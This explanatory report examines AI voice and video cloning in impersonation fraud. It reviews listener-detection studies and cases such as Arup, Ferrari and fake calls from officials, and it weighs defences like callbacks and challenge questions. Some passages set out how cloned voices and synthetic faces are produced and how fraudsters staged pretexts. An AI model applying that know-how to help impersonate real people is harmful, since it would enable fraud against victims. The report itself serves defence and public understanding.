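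Minutes of audio help a clone match a person's **delivery**, meaning their speed, pauses, emphasis and intonation, which vary too much for a few seconds to capture. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that delivery kept improving until the sample reached about ten minutes. Listeners rated how closely the clone's delivery matched a real recording of the same sentence, on a scale from 1 to 5. In English, an ordinary system with a ten-second sample averaged 3.13, and one built for long samples averaged 3.53 with ten minutes. An intermediate version with the same ten minutes but less training in how to use them averaged only 3.20, so a long recording is of limited use if the software can't exploit it.

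**Emotional range** depends on what the person recorded as well as on how much. VALL-E tended to produce angry speech from an angry sample, for example, although Microsoft's evidence for this was a set of demonstrations. A clone made from a calm results call would presumably sound calm, which suits a request for a confidential payment better than a plea from a relative in distress. This limit is weakening, because some newer systems accept written instructions about style. But a person's pitch usually changes a lot when they are frightened or excited, and Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) note in *Finding the Human Voice in AI* that clones often reproduce changes in pitch poorly.

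**Accent** is mainly a problem of training data. Wang and colleagues blamed their weaker results on audiobooks, which contain few accents and mostly one style of reading. Longer samples helped somewhat, but a system trained on few speakers from Glasgow has little data to use when filling in the sounds missing from a Glaswegian's sample. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* refers to these systems' tendency to make accents and styles more uniform. A colleague from the speaker's city might notice this sooner than a foreign bank clerk would.

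Live conversation requires speed, which more recordings of the speaker don't improve. The *dots.tts Technical Report* gives a delay of 85 milliseconds before the first sound when the whole text is ready, and 54 milliseconds when the system speaks while a chatbot is still writing. At those speeds, generating the voice is no longer the slow part of a conversation. The harder problem is deciding what to say. A caller who types replies will be slow, and a chatbot can use only the information it has been given. Voice conversion, which changes the sound of a caller's own speech as he talks, avoids the typing, but the caller still has to answer questions about the company.

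### Can listeners tell?

Barrington and colleagues ran the largest experiment on recognising clones of particular people. They recorded 220 Americans and gave a commercial cloning service each person's answers to two prompts, probably about ten seconds of speech. In the first part, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial.

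When both clips were genuine and from the same person, the typical listener said "same" every time, compared with 83% of the time when one clip was a clone. The figure was 11% for genuine clips of two similar-sounding people, so listeners were not simply agreeing to everything. Only 27% of listeners accepted every clone they heard as the same person, while 59% accepted every genuine same-person pair.

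In the second part, another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or artificial. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, mistaking the other 39% of clones for real voices. At those rates, thinking that a caller sounds real is weak evidence that the caller is genuine. It should multiply the odds by only about 1.7, which would move someone who started out undecided from 50% to 63%.

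Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, gave the software much more speech, about four minutes from each of 40 people. Fifty listeners in Britain judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. In a second experiment with 50 more listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Listeners judged only about 40% of the artificial voices that did not copy anyone to be human.

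The longer samples may not explain why the clones were better. Each clip was a single read sentence, and the researchers removed breaths and background noise from both real and cloned speech and regenerated any clone with obvious faults. The results therefore apply reasonably well to prepared voice messages, since a fraudster can discard bad attempts, but poorly to live calls, where a speaker can't take a sentence back.

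Lavan and colleagues also found that hearing voice clones made listeners more likely to mistake real speech for fake. Listeners called 81% of the human recordings human when the artificial voices in the test were generic, but only 62% of the same recordings when the artificial voices were clones.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, found a similar change over time. In an online game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements on real speech and on fakes from 138 systems. They caught 71% of the fakes, close to the 73% in a smaller 2021 study with the same game. But they recognised only 64% of the real speech, down from 73%. Fakes from commercial systems were the hardest to catch, at 61%. For those systems, a judgement of "real" multiplies the odds that a voice is genuine by about 1.7, nearly the same as in the experiment described earlier. The players were volunteers who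 learned after each clip whether they had been right, which helped them improve a little. One of the researchers also works for a company that sells synthetic voices.

The experiments probably overstate how often a victim would notice a fake, because these listeners knew to listen for one and somebody answering a call at work does not. But Barrington and colleagues found that listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. This is sensible advice, although they could not separate the effect of unscripted speech from that of length, and they did not test live conversation, since the cloned clips were recreations of recorded answers.

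In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell human from artificial voices in the openings of typical scam calls, such as a warning about a bank account. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than chance. The study used only two human speakers and two artificial voices, neither of them a clone, so the result may reflect those four voices more than people's general ability to hear the difference.

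*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises an experiment with fabricated political speeches, in which people found synthetic speech harder to recognise as fake than a voice actor's performance. This modestly supports the view that software is a better explanation than a skilled mimic for how the Fideuram chairman was fooled.

### Familiar voices and telephone lines

Most of this research used strangers' voices, but the fraudsters at Fideuram and in Schwyz had to convince people who knew the speaker. Someone who hears two clips of a stranger's voice in a row is in much the same position as the pump company's new clerk, whereas the controller also remembers how the finance director laughs, hesitates and says his name.

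There is little evidence on whether knowing the speaker helps people spot a fake. In CREST's *synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime*, Hope McVean, a doctoral researcher at Lancaster University, describes a preliminary test in which 120 people identified 63% of the fakes of Donald Trump and about 73% of the fakes of an internet presenter with a smaller following. McVean suggests that familiarity may make people worse at this, because some listeners relied on their opinion of the speaker. One decided that a clip must be genuine because they thought the man in it was an idiot. But the test used only two voices, so the Trump clones may simply have been better, and knowing a president from television is not much like knowing a colleague.

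*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* comes closer to the situation in a fraud. The researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, and 47 of these people rated clones and recordings of themselves and their friend. Another 47 people who knew neither speaker also rated the clones and recordings. Strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy and competent than the recordings, while friends found them less so, or about the same. The closer a clone seemed to the real person, the better friends rated it. This suggests that people who know a voice respond to errors that strangers miss. It does not show that they would recognise a fake, because the listeners were rating character rather than trying to identify a fake caller.

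Similar evidence comes from *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), in which listeners often recognised a familiar person's cloned voice. The paper suggests that recognition may then make mismatches more noticeable. On a call, an employee could first recognise the director's voice and then feel that something is slightly off. Whether he acts on that feeling probably depends more on the pretext than on the voice, since a bad connection or a cold would explain the mismatch.

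None of these listening experiments played clones over a phone line. *RVCBench* (2026), a set of tests for cloning systems, includes compressed audio and a simulated telephone band, but it uses software rather than listeners to score the results. A conventional phone line removes the highest and lowest frequencies, which carry some of the faults that reveal a clone and some of the detail that identifies a person. This probably helps the impersonator, because listeners tend to blame the line when a voice lacks detail.

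Research on background noise supports that guess a little. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) reports that researchers at two British universities found voice clones easier to understand in noise than the people they copied. A noisy line may therefore obscure a clone's words less than a real person's. It is still unknown whether listeners would also recognise the clone's voice as that person's.

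### What deleting recordings can achieve

The pump company's results calls contain about an hour of the finance director's speech a year. Deleting 99% of that would leave 36 seconds, which is longer than any sample in the tests where extra seconds still improved the likeness. Removing most of her recordings would therefore do little to make her voice harder to clone.

Deleting recordings might still make a clone worse at copying her delivery, because that requires minutes of speech. Only people who talk to her often, such as the controller, would be likely to notice the difference. She would also have to find every copy of the recordings, including the trade association's video and any clips posted by audience members. Publishers can also add protective noise to recordings, and cloning companies can check for a speaker's consent.

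A person with no public audio is harder to clone than someone with even a few seconds of it, because those first seconds contribute most to the likeness. When Microsoft's researchers withheld the voice sample from the first stage of VALL-E, similarity fell from 0.59 to 0.24, even though the second stage still had the sample. In their test with varied accents, lengthening the sample from three seconds to ten added only 0.10. To clone someone with no recordings online, a fraudster has to get those first seconds some other way, which takes more effort for each target and may alert the person.

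Few senior executives can stay in that position, because speaking in public is part of the job. A controller, a business partner or a grandparent has a better chance, provided that nobody else has posted a video of them speaking. Even then, an impersonator who finds no recording of one director can choose another who gives interviews, or send a written message, as the Fideuram fraudsters apparently did when they posed as the chief executive.

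## Fake calls at four companies in 2024: Arup, WPP, Wiz and Ferrari

Most listeners in the cloning experiments had never met the speaker. In 2024, fraudsters imitated senior executives to try to deceive people who worked for them at the British engineering firm Arup, the advertising group WPP, the cloud-security company Wiz and the carmaker Ferrari. Arup lost about $25.6 million, and the other three attempts failed. Senior executives at all four companies appear in public recordings, so a lack of public material probably doesn't explain why those three failed.

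### The meeting at Arup

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message in the name of the company's chief financial officer, who was based in Britain. Kong's *'Everyone looked real'* reports that the message concerned a secret transaction. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but set the doubts aside.

The sender invited the employee to a video conference, which The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes as an "encrypted trading meeting" with four to six other people. The employee recognised some of them as finance staff from head office. They asked the employee only for a brief self-introduction. The supposed chief financial officer gave instructions about investments, then ended the meeting abruptly.

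Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five Hong Kong bank accounts, an average of about US$1.7 million per transfer. The employee discovered the fraud only by contacting head office.

Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent, told reporters that the fraudsters had found video and audio on YouTube of the people they imitated in the meeting. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) reports that he also said they had recorded the fake videos beforehand, with no dialogue with the employee. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, gives the same explanation and adds that the fraudster left the meeting on a pretext and continued giving payment instructions by instant message.

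Accounts differ slightly on what footage the fraudsters used. RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reports that they based the characters on genuine past online conferences. If those were internal meetings, somebody must have leaked or stolen the recordings. In its reply, the government mentions public clips instead, but only of the chief financial officer, so it is less clear where the fraudsters found the faces of his finance staff, who would have had less reason to appear on YouTube.

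The pretext allowed a recording to pass for a meeting. Staff often join calls at which senior people announce a decision and leave, and someone who expects only to listen may not notice that the speakers can't answer. The Standard reports that the fraudsters presented the executives as busy, which discouraged interruptions. A simple question about one of the accounts would probably have exposed the fraud.

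The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that the fraudsters told other employees to attend the meeting too, and contacted Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video conferences. A one-to-one conversation is difficult to stage with a recording, so either those calls were also monologues or the fraudsters could respond live in some way that the police did not describe.

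The same method worked again that May. According to the government's reply, an employee of a multinational trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake chief financial officer and sent almost HK$4 million to a local account. Police believe the fraudster altered public videos and played them during the meeting.

Arup has said that the fraudsters did not break into its systems. If so, they found out in some other way that this employee could make large payments, but how they did so is unclear from these reports.

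### How public video becomes a synthetic face

Lip synchronisation is one of several ways to make a synthetic face from public video. It starts with genuine footage of the person. Software that has learned from many videos which mouth shapes accompany which sounds redraws the area around the mouth, frame by frame, to match a new soundtrack. The eyes, gestures and office behind the speaker remain real, so a single filmed talk can supply the voice, face and setting. But the head and hands move as they did in the original, so the result can't respond to anyone.

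Face replacement starts with video of someone other than the person being impersonated, usually the impersonator. In each frame, the software finds the impersonator's face, measures its position and expression, then draws the impersonated person's face to match and blends it into the picture. Some programs need a model trained on many images of one person, and long public videos help because they show the face from different angles. Others need only a photograph or two, which they reduce to a list of numbers describing the face, much as cloning systems do with a voice.

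A related method animates a still portrait. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video research, describes systems that predict a person's expressions and head movements from a speech recording, then generate matching video. Because the movements are only predicted, someone who knows the person may find them uncharacteristic.

Chan told reporters he believed the Arup fraudster had downloaded videos and used AI to add fake voices. His description fits lip synchronisation better than face replacement. It could also fit genuine footage with a new soundtrack, shown at a size or quality that hid the mismatch between lips and voices.

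### Live video since Arup

Live fakes already existed in 2024. After the fraud, Arup's chief information officer tried to make one of himself with free software. In the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025), he recalls that it took about 45 minutes and was not very convincing. Criminals were also using live fakes, in frauds where the fake did not have to resemble anyone the victim knew. The Star's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* (2024) describes a syndicate that replaced its members' faces with those of attractive women on video calls and took about $46 million.

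Generating the picture quickly enough is now a much smaller problem. At 25 frames per second, a live system has 40 milliseconds to produce each frame. *DyStream* (2025) reports a delay of under 34 milliseconds for a talking face made from one image. The system also receives the other person's speech, so the face can react while listening. *LeapTalk* (2026) reports up to 200 frames per second on a single graphics processor. *Hallo-Live* (2026) describes a system that produces speech and a face from text with a delay of 0.94 seconds, but it needs two expensive data-centre processors. A pause that long is noticeable, though many people would blame the connection.

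Live voice fakes may have arrived later than live video fakes. In *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026), Kamil Malinka, a security researcher at Brno University of Technology, said that fraudsters could already respond on video in real time but still prepared most voice attacks in advance. He expected good live voice conversion to be widely available in about three years. It may take less time, since the fastest text-to-speech systems now start producing speech in under a tenth of a second.

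Good fakes also persuade many viewers when nobody is rushing them. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants watched clips and judged whether the speaker was the person named. They accepted 88% of the genuine clips and more than a quarter of the manipulated ones. At those rates, a face that looks right multiplies the odds that the speaker is genuine by at most about 3.5. A convincing face is therefore better evidence than a voice that sounds real, but it is too weak to justify a large payment.

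Hong Kong police advised people to ask a caller to turn their head or cover part of their face. Such requests would have exposed the recording used at Arup. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested similar requests against live face replacement, which can work with a consumer graphics card and a single public photograph. Six volunteers took part in 108 video sessions, 36 with their own faces and 72 with somebody else's. Detection software rated how artificial each face looked while the volunteer sat still and then followed random instructions.

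The researchers measured how often the software would rate a random fake session as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The software scored 0.878 when people sat still and 0.988 when it averaged its ratings over several movements. Turning the head seemed to help, although with only six volunteers the improvement could be chance. Covering part of the face lowered the score against one of the two programs from 0.910 to 0.840, probably because that program was set up to handle a hand in front of the face.

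The fakes also took about a second longer to complete each instruction. Software can measure that delay, but a person on a call would probably blame the network. The full system still accepted 2 of the 72 fake sessions and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine ones. Asking a caller to make a movement is therefore still worthwhile, but a caller who does it correctly could now be a live fake. An employee judging by eye may also do worse than the software.

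### Three attempts that failed

The attempt on **WPP** resembled the one at Arup. In May 2024, The Guardian reported that fraudsters had put a public photograph of WPP's chief executive on a WhatsApp account and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting. In the meeting, they used a voice clone and YouTube footage, and posed as the chief executive off camera by typing in the chat window. Shibu's *Hackers Targeted a $12 Billion Cybersecurity Company With a Deepfake* gives a simpler version, in which a fake of the chief executive attended the meeting, and adds that the fraudsters wanted money and personal information.

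If The Guardian's version is right, the chat window would have let the WPP fraudsters type answers to questions while a recording supplied the face. The Arup fraudsters avoided questions by leaving the call early. None of these accounts identifies what made the target suspicious, so the WPP case is better evidence of what fraudsters could assemble from public material than of what stops them.

**Wiz**'s chief executive described the attack at a conference in October 2024. According to Shibu, the attackers sent dozens of employees a voice message in a clone of the chief executive's voice to get their login credentials. The chief executive said they had made the clone from one of his speeches. He is anxious about public speaking and sounds different on stage, so employees who knew his everyday voice realised the message was not from him.

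This is a single account by the head of a security company, for whom a story about alert staff is good publicity. The explanation is still plausible, because a clone tends to reproduce the delivery in its sample, and a nervous speaker's delivery changes in front of an audience. The attackers also took a risk by contacting so many people. If each of 30 employees had only a 10% chance of noticing something odd, and they judged independently, there would be a 96% chance that at least one noticed. That employee could then warn the others, although one earlier reply might have been enough for the attackers.

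In July 2024, a **Ferrari** executive received WhatsApp messages in the chief executive's name, according to Lepido (2024) in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*. The messages came from an unfamiliar number and mentioned a big acquisition, a non-disclosure agreement and the need for discretion. In a live call that followed, the impersonator said he was using a different phone because the matter was confidential. He wanted help with a currency-hedging transaction for a deal that might run into difficulties over China.

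The voice had the chief executive's southern Italian accent, but the executive who took the call began to notice a slightly mechanical intonation. He said he needed to confirm the caller's identity and asked for the title of a book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up.

Lepido's account comes from unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment, although Bloomberg's reporters saw the messages. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* gives nearly the same account but probably draws on the same reporting, so it does little to confirm the details.

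### The everyday voice

The public material used at Wiz contained the wrong kind of speech. Someone impersonating the pump company's finance director would have a similar problem. She reads prepared remarks and answers analysts carefully on a results call, but when she rings the controller she may interrupt herself, use half-sentences and joke about last month's accounts. An impersonator can't learn how she speaks to the controller from a recording on the investor page, however long it is.

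Better models help a fraudster only partly, because they still copy the delivery in the recording. He could ask some systems to make a formal speaker sound more relaxed, but to get it right he would have to know how she sounds when she is relaxed.

A recording of private speech removes the mismatch. FS-ISAC's *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* (2024), a report from a security group for financial companies, notes that executives' likenesses are available in public media, while impersonators typically capture those of more junior staff through phone calls or online meetings. A junior employee's clone could therefore sound more natural than a chief executive's. Malinka told Šlerka that a fraudster could record someone by asking for directions in the street, though he called this a "very paranoid scenario".

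Podcasts also weaken the limit, because an executive chatting with a friendly host for an hour sounds much closer to her everyday speech than she does in a keynote. The Wiz employees' clue depended on how their chief executive happened to speak in public, so staff elsewhere can't count on having a similar one.

### Private knowledge

The Ferrari question tested knowledge that even a perfect voice clone would not have given the caller. If the real chief executive would answer such a question correctly 95% of the time and an impostor 2% of the time, a correct answer would multiply the odds that the caller is genuine by about 48. In the listening experiments, a listener's judgment that a voice was real multiplied those odds by only about 1.7.

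The executive also chose the question during the call. An impersonator can often find a birthday or a previous employer in public sources, but to prepare for any question about recent conversations, he would need a record of nearly all of them. Even the question about the book would have been a poor test if the chief executive had also recommended it in an interview.

This protection depends on where the conversation took place. If the two men had discussed the book by email or on WhatsApp, a thief with access to either account could have found the title. Companies now record and transcribe many online meetings, and phones and meeting assistants can do the same for in-person conversations. A stolen archive of transcripts would contain private information as well as everyday speech, and a fraudster could use software to search it in seconds instead of reading it before calling.

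If stolen records let an impostor answer half of such questions, a correct answer would multiply the odds that the caller is genuine by only 1.9, barely more than the voice does. But stealing those records takes far more effort than downloading a talk. For an impostor relying only on public pages, a spontaneous question about an unrecorded conversation is still about as hard to answer as it was in 2024.

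### The usual channel

Impersonators can use public video to copy a person without gaining control of that person's phone, email account or company login. The fraudsters who targeted Ferrari had to write from an unfamiliar number and explain it. Those who targeted WPP put the chief executive's photograph on their own WhatsApp account.

LastPass, a password-manager company, described a similar attempt on its own staff in 2024. An employee received WhatsApp calls, texts and at least one voicemail with a clone of the chief executive's voice. The employee ignored them because WhatsApp was outside the company's normal channels and the sender pressed for urgent action. In IT Brew's *How LastPass preps for the next audio deepfaker* (2025), the chief executive credits a clear policy on which channels are official and login controls that protect them. Without such a policy, staff have less reason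 to suspect a message from the boss on an unfamiliar account, because many real bosses send them.

Better voice and video generation does little to weaken this limit, because a more realistic face does not give a fraudster the password to somebody's account. Other kinds of fraud, such as falsifying a caller's number, do weaken it. Šlerka describes a woman in the United States who lost $15,000 after a fraudster imitated her daughter's voice in a call that displayed the daughter's number.

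A familiar number on an incoming call is poor evidence of who is calling. Calling the person back on the number on file is a check that is much harder to defeat, since the fraudster would usually need to divert the real person's calls, take over the phone account or change the number in the records.

### Which attempts become public

Three failures and one success don't show how often such calls work. A company that stops a fraud can present its staff as alert, while a company that loses money has reasons to keep quiet. If fraudsters approach 100 companies and succeed at 20, and a quarter of the 80 that stop the fraud talk about it but only one of the 20 that lose money does, the public will hear of 20 failures and one success. The success rate will appear to be about 5% instead of 20%.

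Police described the case in February 2024 without naming Arup. In May, the South China Morning Post reported that Arup had confirmed it was the victim. Arup's chief information officer has since called for more openness, and believes such frauds happen more often than many people realise.

Police records probably have the opposite bias, because people who lose money have more reason to report a fraud than people who hang up. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ11*, a reply to another legislator, counts three fraud cases involving deepfakes in 2024, alongside 9,204 cases of telephone deception. Victims lost money in all three deepfake cases, which evidently include Arup and the trading company, and probably the syndicate that used false women's faces.

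Surveys don't reliably show how common deepfake attacks on companies are. Shibu cites one by the security company Regula, in which half of companies had faced audio or video deepfake attacks by 2024. In FS-ISAC's report from the same month, only one in ten had encountered deepfake fraud. The surveys may have used different questions and covered different companies, but a fivefold difference leaves the true figure very uncertain.

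The same selection makes it hard to learn from the clues that people remember. The Ferrari executive and the Arup employee both felt suspicious. The LastPass employee noticed that WhatsApp was the wrong channel, but the trading company's employee paid after a false boss made contact on WhatsApp too. The clearest difference between Ferrari and Arup is that the Ferrari executive checked during the call, by asking his question, while the Arup employee checked with head office after the fifteenth transfer.

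## Cloned voices of ministers and officials

Ministers have much less control over public recordings of their voices than executives, who can turn down interviews and whose companies can take old results calls off their websites. Parliaments record debates, broadcasters keep interviews, and voters are entitled to hear the people who govern them, so anyone who wants to clone a minister's voice can find hours of it. The fraudsters who have impersonated officials since 2025 probably had more trouble reaching the right people and giving them a believable reason to talk than finding recordings.

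### The Italian defence minister

In early February 2025, some of Italy's most prominent business people received calls that appeared to come from government offices in Rome. According to a Reuters report carried by StratNews Global, the callers posed as defence ministry officials, then passed the phone to a man they said was the defence minister, Guido Crosetto. He asked for money to free Italian journalists kidnapped in the Middle East.

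The journalists did not exist, but Iran had released a real Italian journalist from a Tehran prison only weeks earlier, according to The Star's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation*. The supposed minister said that the government could not be seen to be behind the payments, which explained the secrecy and the appeal to private citizens. The one businessman known to have paid believed that the Bank of Italy would reimburse him.

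Press reports identify at least nine business leaders or families the gang approached. They include a fashion designer, the heads of two luxury-goods companies, and the owners of a supermarket chain and a firearms manufacturer. The man who paid was an oil businessman and former owner of the football club Inter Milan. ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* reports that investigators believe others may have paid too.

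He sent almost €1 million in two transfers, and the gang asked for another million, according to ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025). He then went to the police. LaPresse (2025) reports that the Carabinieri traced the money to a Dutch bank account, which Milan prosecutors had blocked by 12 February, about a week after he paid. The Fideuram fraudsters, by contrast, reportedly converted the missing millions into cryptocurrency.

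Prosecutors were investigating two foreign nationals. Espansione TV (2025) reported that by 20 February investigators had taken statements from everyone who had spoken to the false minister, a false general or their supposed staff. Some of these witnesses worked for the industrial families, so the callers did not always reach the head of the family directly.

Crosetto said the fraudsters had used AI to imitate his voice. As at Fideuram, the published evidence for this is mainly that a listener found the voice convincing. The businessman told *La Repubblica* that "it all seemed real". The order of the calls probably made the voice more convincing, since a minister's staff often place his calls, and someone who has just spoken to an aide expects to hear the minister next.

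### The White House chief of staff and the secretary of state

In May 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that somebody was impersonating Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. According to SecurityWeek, senators, governors and business leaders received texts and calls from a person who seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone. Some who answered heard a voice that sounded like hers. Commsrisk quotes the *Journal* as saying that FBI officials did not believe a foreign nation was involved.

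The impostor had excellent contact details but made noticeable mistakes. According to Krebs on Security (2025), some lawmakers became suspicious when the supposed chief of staff asked questions about President Trump that Wiles should have been able to answer. One received a request for a cash transfer. Many of the messages had broken grammar and were more formal than Wiles's own, and they did not come from her number. Employees at Ferrari, Wiz and LastPass had noticed similar faults in 2024.

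A few weeks later, in mid-June, somebody impersonated the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*, a Reuters report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, describes how the impersonator contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal. The impersonator left voicemails in an artificial voice for at least two of them and texted one an invitation to talk on Signal. The people who received voicemails could not question the speaker, as in the recorded meeting at Arup.

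The State Department warned its embassies and consulates about the impersonator in a cable dated 3 July. The department judged that the impersonator probably wanted "access to information or accounts". According to Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025), the cable described no direct cyber threat to the department, but warned that information shared with a third party could be exposed if the people targeted were compromised.

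### The FBI's warnings

The FBI had issued a public warning on 15 May 2025, two weeks before the *Journal*'s story. The agency said that since April, people posing as senior US officials had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages, many of them to current or former officials and their contacts. After some friendly conversation, the sender might suggest moving to another messaging platform and send a malicious link. Anyone who took over an official's account this way could use its contact details to approach more targets.

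In a second notice in December, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, the FBI dated the activity back to at least 2023 and added officials' relatives and personal acquaintances to the list of targets. Most approaches began with a text message and moved almost immediately to an encrypted app. The impersonators discussed a subject the target knew well, offered a meeting with the president, or said a company was considering the target for its board.

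Some impersonators then asked the target to send money abroad or provide a copy of a passport. Others asked for an introduction to somebody the target knew, or for an authentication code that would let them copy the target's contact list to their own device.

### Impersonations in 2026

In August 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, exchanged messages with someone posing as Wiles. He had been in office for less than a month and wanted good relations with the White House, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026). He became suspicious after a few messages and reported them. Burnham said the exchange was minimal and "of zero consequence", but nobody has published the messages. The impostor never spoke to him, so did not need a voice clone.

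The White House said that the incident had nothing to do with a hack of Wiles's devices. In New England Public Media's *British Prime Minister targeted by texting scam* (2026), Sam Blewett, the Politico reporter who broke the story, suggests that the approach was also plausible because President Trump is known for taking and making calls on his own phone. A text from his chief of staff therefore seems less strange than it would under a more formal president.

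Other impersonators still used a likeness. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a fake prime minister of Singapore who appeared on a Zoom call and helped to take US$3.8 million from a stranger. In October, Mexican authorities announced the arrest of a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, members of his family and a bodyguard. The group is suspected of using cloned voices to extort judges, governors and employees of the presidency, according to *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (Jamaica Observer, 2026). The FBI announced no arrests in its December notice on the American campaign.

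### Which input was scarce

More recordings of a secretary of state's public speech would hardly help an impersonator approach more people or deceive more of those he approaches. The likeness of a cloned voice barely improves after about thirty seconds of audio, so another hour of Rubio's speeches would have added almost nothing. Private phone numbers are a scarce input, since the number of a fourth foreign minister would have given the impersonator another person to approach.

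A chief of staff speaks in public less often than a minister does, but thirty seconds of Wiles's voice is still easy to find. The person who imitated her also had something much rarer, a list of the people she talks to. A contact list gives an impersonator phone numbers and shows who knows the official, and therefore who might answer a message in her name.

The requests in the FBI's December notice support this view. Impersonators tend to ask for what they lack, and the notice lists requests for contact lists and introductions but none for recordings.

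Impersonators can also use one stolen contact list to obtain others. Suppose, as an invented example, that a list holds 500 numbers and one person in 200 hands over an authentication code. Each theft then leads to 2.5 more lists on average, although the lists will overlap. If only one person in 1,000 hands over a code, the average falls to half a list, and the campaign fades unless the impersonators find numbers elsewhere. A small change in how people protect their contacts could therefore have a large effect.

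Impersonators also reached senior politicians before convincing voice clones were widely available. In 2022, a hoaxer posing as Ukraine's prime minister got through to the British defence and home secretaries, according to PoliticsHome's *Downing Street Says Russian State Was Behind Hoax Calls*. Britain was supporting Ukraine in a war, so its ministers had good reason to take the call.

The Italian case fits the argument less well. Nobody has reported how the callers obtained the numbers, and a wealthy family's office may be easy to ring. The pretext seems to have mattered most, and the callers could have built it from the news. The Wiles case also shows that a good contact list is not enough, since her impersonator reached many powerful people but failed to sound like someone who worked with the president. Contact data therefore seems to be the scarce input for starting a conversation with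 an official's circle, while keeping the conversation going depends more on the pretext and private knowledge.

### Where the contact details came from

| Case | Was a voice used? | What is known about the contact details |
|---|---|---|
| Italian defence minister, 2025 | Yes | Origin not reported |
| White House chief of staff, 2025 | In some calls | Apparently stolen from her personal contacts |
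| US secretary of state, 2025 | In voicemails | Origin not reported |
| Messages to the British prime minister, 2026 | No | Origin not reported |

The Wiles case is the only one with a reported source, her stolen contact list. Trump told reporters that the culprits had "breached the phone". Wiles told associates that someone had hacked her contacts, which could have happened without a breach of the phone itself, because phones often copy their contact lists to computers and online accounts. Either way, the theft exposed the numbers of senators and executives who may have guarded them carefully.

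Data from brokers could have served a similar purpose. *Top US officials' personal data available online* (Tamsut, 2025) summarises an investigation by the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, which used commercial data-search services to find mobile numbers and email addresses of top American security officials, including the national security adviser and the defence secretary. The magazine also found some passwords, which people rarely publish, so some of this material had probably leaked before a company made it searchable. Neither the *Spiegel* findings nor the reports on Rubio link this data to his impersonator.

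Public pages also contain such numbers. After the Burnham story, Politico's reporters looked for cabinet ministers' numbers online and found three. Blewett said the defence secretary's took about 20 seconds to find. The Washington Examiner's *Andy Burnham insists 'zero consequence' from falling for Susie Wiles impersonator* (2026) says the numbers had appeared online "since the scam", but Politico's account establishes only when its reporters found them, and they may have been there for years. Nothing published shows that the impostor found Burnham's own number this way.

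An impersonator can use an official's exposed phone number to call the official, or to pose as the official to someone else. InternetUA's *Politico* (2026) reports a warning from Prerana Joshi, a researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, that impersonators could make calls that appear to come from ministers' numbers. The people who called the Italian businessman apparently did something similar with the numbers of government offices.

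### Can officials protect their contact details?

Limiting new recordings can't protect ministers, because existing ones are more than enough to clone their voices. Protecting contact data looks more promising. In a June 2025 letter, Senator Ron Wyden urged the FBI to advise people at risk to opt out of data brokers, among other precautions. Laws that make brokers delete data could spare these people some of that work.

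One objection is that officials' phone numbers circulate widely anyway. Mitchell (2023) reports in *Rishi Sunak's mobile phone number 'published online' in major security breach* that the then prime minister's long-standing personal number had leaked, two years after it emerged that Boris Johnson's had been online for 15 years. Politicians give their numbers to journalists, donors and colleagues long before they reach high office.

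A simple calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose 1,000 people have a minister's number and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking their contacts in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, in one year and about 95% over three years. Deleting the number from a website does little to change this, because so many other copies exist.

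If the minister takes a new number and gives it to only 50 people, the yearly chance falls to about 5%. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to trying to retrieve an old number than to replacing it. British ministers already receive secure government devices for official business, but a separate device helps only if they stop answering official messages on the old one. Some of their contacts will want to keep using the number they know.

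The objection is also weaker for contact lists than for individual numbers. Someone who finds the defence secretary's number on a website still doesn't know which foreign ministers, relatives and party donors would expect to hear from him. Even if officials' own numbers are already public, they can protect their contact lists by securing the accounts that hold them and refusing to share authentication codes.

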